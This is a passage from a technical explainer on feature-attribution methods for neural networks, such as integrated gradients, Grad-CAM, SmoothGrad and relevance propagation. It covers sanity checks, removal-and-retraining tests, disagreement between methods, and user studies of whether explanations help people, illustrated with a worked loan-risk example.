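Sundararajan and colleagues give a starker example, a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), their method assigns the whole output of 1 to the first feature, because that feature is the smaller one all along the line between the two points. Shapley values give each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". Their method corresponds to a cost-sharing rule that Aumann and Shapley published in 1974. Sundararajan and Najmi describe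 that rule as one of several ways to extend Shapley values to continuous quantities.

### Other baselines

As with Shapley values, the attributions for the same applicant depend on the baseline:

| Baseline | Risk at the baseline | Late payments | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem (0, 0) | 10% | 35 | 25 |
| Half of each (0.5, 0.5) | 32.5% | 21.25 | 16.25 |
| Late payments only (1, 0) | 30% | 0 | 40 |
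| High debt only (0, 1) | 20% | 50 | 0 |

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and has a score near zero. For images they used black, but they note that random noise would also qualify. With a black baseline, black pixels get no attribution because they do not differ from it.

The method did find flaws. In a network that predicts the activity of molecules, atoms with different neighbours got identical attributions, which led the researchers to a fault in how the network combined information about atoms and bonds. In a network that classifies questions, the method showed that the name "Charles" counted as evidence that the answer would be yes or no.

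### SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation

Saliency maps of photographs usually look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that this came from meaningless local variation. They altered an image so slightly that nobody could see the difference, and the derivatives for a single pixel still fluctuated strongly along the way. Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients of n noisy copies of the image:

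SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ gradient at (x + random noise)

The SmoothGrad paper recommends noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values, and reports little change beyond 50 noisy copies of the image. In the loan model, SmoothGrad leaves the derivatives at 50 and 40 because they change at a constant rate, so the noise cancels out.

Smilkov and colleagues looked at 200 images and found the smoothed maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients or integrated gradients. But visual coherence is weak evidence of faithfulness. As they acknowledge, the scattered pixels in an unsmoothed map may be central to the network's decision.

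Guided backpropagation produces even sharper pictures by changing the backward pass. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero. Guided backpropagation also sets negative values to zero at these units during the backward pass, so its result is no longer the derivative of anything the network computes.

### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) calculates gradients at a late layer of a convolutional network instead of at the pixels. Convolutional networks scan an image for many small patterns. Each layer outputs a stack of grids called feature maps, and each map shows where one pattern occurs. In the last convolutional layer, the patterns may correspond to whole parts of objects, such as ears.

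Grad-CAM first averages the derivative of the class score y over all Z positions in each feature map Aₖ, which gives the map a single weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

map(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ(i, j))

If two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2, and their values at some position are 3 and 1, the weighted sum there is 1.3. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative sums because those regions probably belong to other classes.

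The result is a coarse heat map, only 14 by 14 for some standard networks, which the software enlarges to cover the image. Unlike the output of guided backpropagation, the map differs clearly between classes. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for each class covers the correct animal. When the maps were used to draw boxes around objects, the error rate was 56.5 percent, compared with 61.1 percent for plain gradients on the same network. The network's misclassifications account for 30.4 percentage points of each figure. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the heat map by the output of guided backpropagation to recover fine detail such as stripes.

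### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, do without derivatives. Their method starts with the network's output, which they call relevance, and passes it back one layer at a time until it reaches the pixels. Each unit j divides its relevance Rⱼ among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

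relevance passed from j to i = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the value of input i multiplied by its weight, and zⱼ is the sum of these products for unit j plus the unit's constant. A unit's relevance is the sum of the relevance it receives from the units above it.

This small network matches the loan model for all four kinds of applicant:

risk = 10 + 20L + 10D + 30 × ReLU(L + D − 1)

For the applicant with both problems, the output of 70 divides into 10 for the constant, 20 for late payments (L), 10 for debt (D) and 30 for the ReLU unit. The unit's input was 1 from L, 1 from D and −1 from its own constant, a total of 1, so its 30 is redistributed as 30 to L, 30 to D and −30 to the constant. In total, late payments get 50, debt gets 40 and the constants get −20. These still add up to 70, but the features' shares are the same as with gradient times input.

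The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. For contributions of 5 and −4.9, which total 0.1, it splits one point of relevance into 50 and −49. One remedy is to add a small number to the divisor. Adding 0.4 shrinks the shares to 10 and −9.8 but loses 80 percent of the relevance. Another remedy divides relevance separately among the positive and negative contributions, using two weights that add up to 1. Weights of 2 and −1 give shares of 2 and −1, which preserve the total relevance.

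Bach and colleagues define layer-wise relevance propagation by the requirement that it conserve relevance, so many rules qualify and an analyst has to pick one. The scores also depend on how the network is implemented. Sundararajan and colleagues show that two small networks can give the same output for every input and still get different relevance scores.

| Method | What it needs | What it returns |
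|---|---|---|
| Gradient | One backward pass | Sensitivity to a small change in each input |
| Gradient times input | One backward pass | Shares that may not add up to the difference |
| Integrated gradients | A baseline and many backward passes | Shares that add up to the difference from the baseline |
| SmoothGrad | A noise level and about 50 backward passes | Average sensitivity near the input |
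| Grad-CAM | A backward pass to a late layer | A coarse map of regions for one class |
| Relevance propagation | The value of every unit and a rule | Shares of the output itself |

### Randomising the weights and the labels

By 2018 there were many such methods, and researchers often chose between them by how convincing the pictures looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. A map that hardly changes when all the learned weights are replaced can't explain what the network learned. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95 percent of them. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

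"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned, using a large photograph classifier and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was randomized. Even for a network trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation marked most of a digit as positive evidence.

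The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The outline of a bird remained visible after they randomised many layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution stayed similar. When the ranking took the signs of the attributions into account, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Both methods multiply gradients by the input or by its difference from a baseline, so the shape of the picture remains visible in the map even if the gradient is random.

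Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model or training data. Its output closely resembled the maps from guided backpropagation. The researchers traced part of the resemblance to the structure of convolutional networks. In a network with one convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges stand out even when the weights are random. A person who sees the outline of a bird in a map may therefore mistake it for proof that the network recognised the bird.

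### Objections to the checks

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some methods failed sanity checks because of the tasks used. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so maps for a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it, which is correct for the trained network. They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Maps from guided backpropagation and plain gradients covered both photographs for an untrained network, but only the relevant one for the trained network.

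This shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. But it doesn't make the method safe to rely on for ordinary photographs, where a user can't tell whether an outline comes from the network or the picture. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that, when done carefully, the check may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem with how the randomisation test compares maps. SSIM, a common measure of similarity between two maps, includes a factor that is close to zero when the maps are uncorrelated. Pure noise therefore gets nearly the best possible score, and noisy methods such as plain gradients have an advantage over smooth ones. In tests that blurred parts of an image and measured how the output changed, guided backpropagation and several forms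 of relevance propagation did much better than plain gradients, the reverse of their ranking in the randomisation test.

Randomising only the upper layers also leaves part of the network intact. If a patch of grass has no effect on the lower layers' output, it can't affect the upper layers, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark before and after randomisation. In a network with connections that skip layers, Binder and colleagues found that the class scores before and after randomising a layer were still clearly correlated, so a faithful explanation should stay partly the same.

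Integrated gradients performs better in comparisons that keep the signs of the attributions. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the rank correlation again fell close to zero once the last layer was random, and all methods that leave gradients unmodified responded to the change. Researchers now tend to treat the test as one check among several. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as a complementary diagnostic and reports that, for one variant of relevance propagation, the rank correlation between attributions before and after randomisation was about 1.00. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends reporting at least one randomisation check together with measures of stability and faithfulness, such as tests that remove the highlighted features.

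### Heat maps on medical images

Saliency maps could help a doctor notice that a classifier has responded to the wrong part of a scan. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) examined this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a convolutional network and a transformer on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then tested both there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi.

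Across 520 findings at Stanford, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline 57.5 percent of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1 percent for the transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark one point, placed it inside the outline 88.8 percent of the time. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* summarises an earlier comparison of seven methods on chest X-rays, which also found that Grad-CAM did best and that all seven differed significantly from human readers.

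A map that misses a tumour may still be right about the network. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) discusses a set of brain scans in which tumour type can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumour. If a classifier used those parts, a faithful map would miss the tumour. Conversely, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) points out that a map can overlap a lesion because of the structure of the image or how it was prepared, even if the model used other evidence.

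Chapagai and colleagues therefore also tested whether the maps reveal mistakes. For each finding a network reported, they measured how concentrated the map was on the chest, relative to the chest's share of the image. About half to two thirds of the reported findings were false alarms, so a warning sign would have been valuable. For the convolutional network, the table shows how well this concentration separates correct findings from false alarms, measured by AUC (0.5 is guessing).

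| Test site | Concentration of the map | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The maps were useless as a warning of errors at the first two sites and somewhat informative in Hanoi. But an error detector set up at the training hospital had learned to treat concentrated maps as a slight sign of error. The opposite was true in Hanoi, so adding the maps made the detector worse there. LIME and SHAP showed the same shift between the training hospital and Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues think that much of the shift came from the different mix of findings at each hospital. Their results rule out a gain of more than 0.011 from adding the maps to a detector set up in advance, for either network at any site.

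Both networks' maps had passed the randomisation test, with correlations near zero after the researchers randomised the final layer, so the maps depended on what the networks had learned. But a false positive is usually caused by something in the chest, so its map looks as plausible as the map for a correct finding. Before Grad-CAM removes negative values, the convolutional network's map sums to its score for the finding, apart from a constant and a scaling factor, so the map adds only the location of the evidence.

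In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists looked at saliency maps for a model that diagnoses a muscle disease and complained of "very broad and generic" highlights. Five fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust.

Chapagai and colleagues recommend that a hospital adopting a classifier use labelled local cases to adjust the thresholds at which the classifier reports a finding. At Stanford, the convolutional network detected only 0.8 percent of patients with fluid in the lungs (oedema), compared with 42.4 percent at the training hospital. It still ranked Stanford's oedema patients above most others, with an AUC of 0.83, so a lower threshold would have detected many more of them.

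## Testing whether an attribution is faithful

There is usually no known correct attribution to compare against. Radiologists can mark where a disease is on a scan, but not which pixels a network relied on. Even for the loan model, whose formula we can read, 20, 35 and 50 points are all reasonable answers for late payments. Randomisation checks can expose an attribution map that ignores what a network learned, but a map that passes them may still highlight the wrong pixels. Most other tests remove the highlighted features and measure the effect.

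### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes features one at a time, starting with the highest attribution, and records the model's output after each step. If the model relies most on the features with the highest attributions, the output should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the features in the same order, so the output should rise quickly and a larger area is better.

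For the applicant with both problems, removing late payments first lowers the risk from 70 percent to 20 and then 10, while removing debt first lowers it from 70 to 30 and then 10. The average heights of the two curves are 30 and 35, so ranking late payments first scores better on the test. But the score depends only on the order of the features, so Shapley values (35 and 25), gradients (50 and 40) and LIME's coefficients (40 and 30) all get the same score because they all rank late payments first.

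Both tests are still in use. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026), for example, reports them alongside several other measures. Their main weakness is that a photograph with half its pixels greyed out is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the input is strange rather than because the evidence is gone. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) greyed out a random 90 percent of the pixels in a large set of photographs, and a network's accuracy fell from 76.7 to 0.5 percent. Even a random ranking, which contains no information about the network, therefore produces a steep curve.

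One remedy is to train the model on inputs with missing features. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained a language model on text with masked words, so that inputs with words removed resemble its training data. This only helps if the developer is willing to train the model that way.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain) that works with any network architecture:

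1. Calculate an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels, say the top half, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

A larger fall in accuracy indicates a better ranking. Because the retrained network has seen grey pixels in training, a fall is more likely to mean that information has been lost. After random removal of 90 percent of the pixels, retrained networks were still right 63.5 percent of the time.

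The test is expensive. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. They also tried the reverse test, keeping only the highest-ranked pixels, where higher accuracy is better. These are some of the accuracies on the large photograph dataset:

| Ranking | Top 50% removed | Top 90% removed | Only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 69.1% | 63.5% | 63.6% |
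| Edge detector | 71.6% | 65.9% | 65.8% |
| Gradient | 71.0% | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 72.0% | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| Guided backpropagation | 71.2% | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 41.6% | 11.1% | 63.3% |
| VarGrad | 39.2% | 10.4% | 53.4% |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients across noisy copies of an input, while VarGrad takes their variance. VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad did far better than random in the removal tests. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than random in nearly every test, and ordinary SmoothGrad was no better. Hooker and colleagues concluded that many popular methods are no better than choosing features at random.

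Restatements of that conclusion look too strong given the last column, where the three methods that did worse than random in the removal test did better than random in the keeping test. The sign of the attributions partly explains this. The rankings ran from the most positive value to the most negative, so a pixel that counted strongly against the predicted class ranked as the least important and stayed in the picture. Both ends of the ranking were informative, since on photographs of food, networks trained on only the top tenth of SmoothGrad's ranking reached 83.3 percent accuracy and networks trained on only the bottom tenth reached 83.1. When Hooker and colleagues squared the attributions, which removes the signs, the three methods did slightly better than random in the removal test too.

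### What ROAR rewards

ROAR scores newly trained networks, not the one the attribution was meant to explain. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR therefore indicates how well a method finds the key features of a dataset.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives a simple example. Suppose the label depends only on the first of two features. One attribution selects whichever feature the model relies on, and another always selects the first. The second attribution contains no information about the model, but it gets the better ROAR score because ROAR then always removes the feature that determines the label.

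The shape of the removed area also matters. If an attribution outlines a bird exactly, the new network may learn to recognise the bird-shaped hole. Researchers developed a variant, ROAD, to reduce this leak. But attributions that mark solid shapes can also gain an unfair advantage, because a network can often fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours. Song and colleagues randomly removed half of each image in a dataset of bird species and retrained the network. Accuracy was 71.0 percent when they removed scattered pixels and 28.2 percent when they removed a single random rectangle.

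Blurring the maps from several attribution methods improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78, even though blurring a map without using the model cannot add information about the model. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) similarly reports that smoothing brought one method's score level with Grad-CAM's.

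This probably partly explains why VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad did well, since they tended to remove whole objects. Clumping may also explain their low scores in the table's last column, because a tenth of the pixels, gathered in one clump, may show only part of an object. On the same photographs, both methods did better than random when the researchers kept 30 percent or more of the pixels.

### Planted ground truth

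Researchers can also generate synthetic data, so that they know which features matter. Hooker and colleagues generated examples with 16 features, of which only four contained any information about the label. They then ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. In an ordinary deletion test, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, as in ROAR, accuracy did not fall until all 12 had been removed. Hooker and colleagues took this as proof that retraining is necessary.

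I would read the result differently if the question is which features the model uses, because the features that carry the signal are not always the ones the model uses. All 16 features in the generated data shared a strong source of noise, so a linear model could use the other 12 to cancel the noise in the four that carry the signal. If x₁ is signal plus noise and x₂ is the same noise, a model that computes x₁ − x₂ relies on x₂, even though x₂ alone carries no information about the label. Deleting x₂ should therefore hurt the model's predictions.

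It is safer to check the trained model as well. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) pasted a hospital tag onto only the pre-puberty images in a training set of children's hand X-rays. To confirm that a network relied on the tag, they added it to X-rays that the network had put in other classes. They counted a network as relying on the tag if it then switched more than 85 percent of them to pre-puberty, and as normal if it switched fewer than 10 percent for this and two other planted signals. They did the same with photographs of dog breeds.

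For images with the tag, the test compared each method's map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Hands, network uses tag | Hands, network ignores tag | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
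| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlight a tag almost as much when the network doesn't use it as when it does. For dogs, the gradient maps highlight an unused tag slightly more than a used one. A bright tag is therefore weak evidence of a flaw.

Planted tests also have limits. The ideal map is correct only if the network uses the whole tag and nothing else, but the network might recognise just one letter. A pasted tag is simpler and stronger than most natural signals, so a method that finds the tag may miss those.

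### Disagreement between methods

When the correct attribution is unknown, many analysts run several methods and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 said they almost always compared methods this way, and 21 had seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction.

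Nearly all of them thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, so Krishna and colleagues measured agreement by order and sign. Four of their measures take the top k features from each explanation and calculate the share that match:

- **Feature agreement** counts features that are in both lists.
- **Rank agreement** counts those that are also in the same position.
- **Sign agreement** counts those in both lists with the same sign.
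- **Signed rank agreement** requires the same position and the same sign.

Suppose one explanation lists, in order of importance, late payments (+), debt (+) and loan size (+), and another lists late payments (+), loan size (−) and debt (+). Feature agreement is 3/3, sign agreement is 2/3, and rank agreement and signed rank agreement are both 1/3. Two further measures compare how the explanations order a set of features chosen by the user. One is the rank correlation, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

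Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but they compared each method's top five features, and any two sets of five from seven must share at least three. For a network that classified news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 across large patches, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 across pixels.

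On tabular data, gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from one pair disagreed strongly with methods from the other. The first pair measures sensitivity and the second divides the output among the features, so they can disagree without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* links disagreement to differences in the methods' assumptions, such as the reference input and how they perturb the data.

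Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions to see how they chose between them. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 67 percent of the cases where it was an option, and gradient times input in 7 percent. The most common reasons were a method's theory or publication date (33 percent), a match with intuition (32 percent), and a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23 percent). Intuition is a poor guide here because people most need an explanation when a model does something unexpected.

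Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring fidelity or something similar. The paper's widely quoted 86 percent, the share who used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, is 12 of these 14 participants.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more. That would spare analysts from choosing between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. Agreement on one model may also not last. Caraker and colleagues showed that the ranking of correlated features can flip when a lender retrains its model.

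### A theorem about SHAP and integrated gradients

People often use feature attributions to infer how a model responds to changes in a feature. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that some attribution methods can do no better than guessing at this when the class of possible models is moderately rich, as it is for neural networks. The theorem covers attributions that satisfy the completeness and linearity axioms, including SHAP and integrated gradients.

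A model with one feature shows why. Suppose an applicant's debt is 40 percent of her income, the baseline is no debt, and there are three possible models:

| Model | Risk with no debt | Risk at 40% | Attribution to debt | Effect of slightly more debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rises steadily | 10% | 40% | +30 | Risk rises |
| B: rises to 50% at a ratio of 30%, then falls | 10% | 40% | +30 | Risk falls |
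| C: falls from 60%, then matches A near 40% | 60% | 40% | −20 | Risk rises |

Completeness makes the attribution equal the total rise in risk from the baseline to the applicant, but it does not constrain the slope of the curve at the applicant. A reader who sees +30 therefore cannot tell model A, where risk is rising at that point, from model B, where it is falling. If the reader answers "risk rises" with probability p, the answer is right for A with probability p and for B with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the reader tossed a coin.

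The same thing happens with many features. We can add to any model a curve that depends only on debt and is zero near the applicant but not at the baseline. Because SHAP and integrated gradients are linear, debt's attribution then changes, even though the model behaves exactly as before near the applicant.

The theorem is about the worst case, and a lender's real model may be more like A than B. But *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a similar problem in practice for 116 internal features of a language model. SHAP scores correlated at 0.26 with the size of the effect of changing a feature directly, and at −0.05 with the direction of that effect.

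The attributions can still be correct. The +30, for example, correctly describes the difference between the applicant and someone with no debt, but it doesn't show whether paying off a little debt would help her.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. If the applicant wants to know what would happen at a debt ratio of 35 percent, the lender can find out by running the model once more with that value. Model A gives 36 percent and model B gives 45 percent.

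Broader questions need more queries, but the number is still manageable. Suppose a regulator asks what share of applicants would get a lower predicted risk if they had 5 points less debt. The lender can draw about 9,600 applicants at random and run the model twice for each, once with their actual debt and once with 5 points less. This is enough to estimate the share to within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence, however complex the model is.

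The regulator still has to decide whether other features, such as monthly repayments, should change along with debt. She also has to know which feature to ask about.

### Signals that nobody suspects

One of the main reasons for using attributions is to find flaws that nobody has thought of. The students who noticed snow behind the wolves had an easy case because the snow was easy to see. Adebayo and colleagues tested harder cases.

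They first compared maps from a network that relied on the tag with maps from a normal network, using only images without the tag. They concluded that the maps would not alert a user to this reliance, but the similarity scores support that less clearly. On hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation but between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other three methods, which the paper describes as weak. Still, a user with only one network has nothing to compare its maps with. When the planted signal was a blurred background, all the methods performed poorly even if the tester knew about it.

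Their experiment with 200 people is better evidence. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious signals. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw the training examples that most influenced a prediction, and some saw scores from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, such as stripes. The table gives the median ratings.

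| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations alone made people somewhat more cautious about the flawed model, but only the group given both a warning and TCAV rejected it. TCAV needs someone to supply the concept, so it is a way to test a suspicion they already have.

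*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanation methods may be effective at detecting unknown signals. But it also compares explanations of flawed and normal models, so a person looking at a single model may not notice the differences it detects.

These experiments also assume that nobody is trying to conceal the flaw. A developer can build a model whose bias does not show up in perturbation-based explanations such as LIME and SHAP, a risk that Krishna and colleagues mention as well.

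Once someone suspects that a network relies on a particular signal, the quickest check is to add that signal to images and count how many predictions change, which requires no attribution. Adebayo and colleagues used this check to establish which networks relied on the tag, and a hospital could do the same with its own scans.

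## Whether explanations help their readers

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if it helps its reader do something, such as predict the model's outputs, catch its mistakes, or make better decisions. An explanation that helps with one of these may not help with the others. A loan officer who knows the loan model's formula can predict every output. But if the bank recorded an applicant's late payments by mistake, she has to discover that from the applicant's file, because the formula works the same way on wrong records. Even if she catches some of the model's mistakes, her decisions may not improve. Suppose the model is right about 80 of 100 applicants, and she overrides it for ten of them. If she is right about only four of the ten, the final decisions are right for 78.

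### Apartment prices with a visible formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested all three in experiments with 3,800 people. They pre-registered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting data. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood, and all but one group had help from a linear regression. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the groups with the model saw the same predictions. Only the presentation of the model varied between those groups. It used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and the researchers either showed its coefficients or hid them.

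In the first experiment, participants guessed the model's prediction for each of 12 apartments, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, so its predictions for these two were far too high.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output. On the ten ordinary apartments, however, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, although both groups would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions. On a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the model's inflated prediction than people who could not. The researchers had invented that apartment, so it had no true price. On the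 other unusual apartment, which was real, people who saw the coefficients also made larger errors, and people without any model were the most accurate.

| Experiment | People | What changed | Effect of visible coefficients on correcting the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match the rest of the country | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No significant difference |
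| 4 | 800 | Half were warned about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

Anchoring may have contributed to the harm in the first two experiments, where people who knew the formula had just worked out the model's high figure, which may have pulled up their own estimates. But the harm remained in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing step. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers distracted people from the apartment, which fits the effect of the warning. It also fits the results for people who saw all eight coefficients. They were the worst at predicting the model's output and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments, though the researchers had not planned that analysis.

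The researchers themselves used the coefficients to find a feature that the model overvalued, and designed the misleading apartments around it. Doctors could similarly spot the asthma term in the pneumonia model. A readable model may therefore help someone who audits it in advance more than someone who uses it case by case.

### Data scientists who trust the charts

The apartment experiments used online workers and one simple model, so experts might do better. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 people at a large technology company a dataset, a trained model and a tool for explaining it. Six got plots of an additive model (an Explainable Boosting Machine), and five got SHAP plots of a boosted tree ensemble. The task contained six common problems. For example, the researchers had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to the average, 38, as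 careless handling of missing values might do. As a result, the predicted chance of a high income jumped at 38.

Only four of the 11 noticed the jump. Another participant saw it and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of suspicion as a find. Participants still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Nobody worked without a tool, so the study can't show that the charts made people less careful.

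Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Some saw real charts, while others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important feature appeared as the most important. The altered charts lowered people's confidence in the model but not in the explanations, and did not significantly change how ready for use people thought the model was. Across all groups, about two thirds leaned towards deploying it. Many gave their intuition or the mere existence of the charts as a reason.

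People given plots of the additive model answered factual questions about their charts more accurately than people given SHAP plots, and found the work less demanding. The nonsense charts also made them more sceptical of the model. These results favour additive models, although the two tools also drew their charts differently.

### Which explanations help people predict a model

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether five kinds of explanation help people predict a model's output. They recruited 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics and used two neural networks, one for film reviews and one for predicting income from census data. In one test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the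 other test, they saw an input with the model's prediction and predicted its output for an altered version, first without an explanation and then with one.

The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so students could not succeed by guessing the true answer. They also had to answer every question, whereas in the earlier comparison of LIME and anchors they could answer "I don't know". The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw explanations. The first two columns of numbers combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

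| Explanation | Census data | Film reviews | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Most similar stored example | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Small edits that flip the prediction | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four together | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant, those for LIME on census data and for stored examples on altered inputs. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20, so the evidence for either method is moderate. Some of the other methods may also help, because the margins of error were around 10 points.

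The model's output on an altered input can be hard to predict because an explanation of the original may not apply. In one case, the anchor for a positive review was the single word "bittersweet", which the altered review replaced with "teary". The rule no longer applied, so students learned nothing from it about the new prediction. Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that people who rated an explanation highly were more likely to predict the model's output correctly afterwards.

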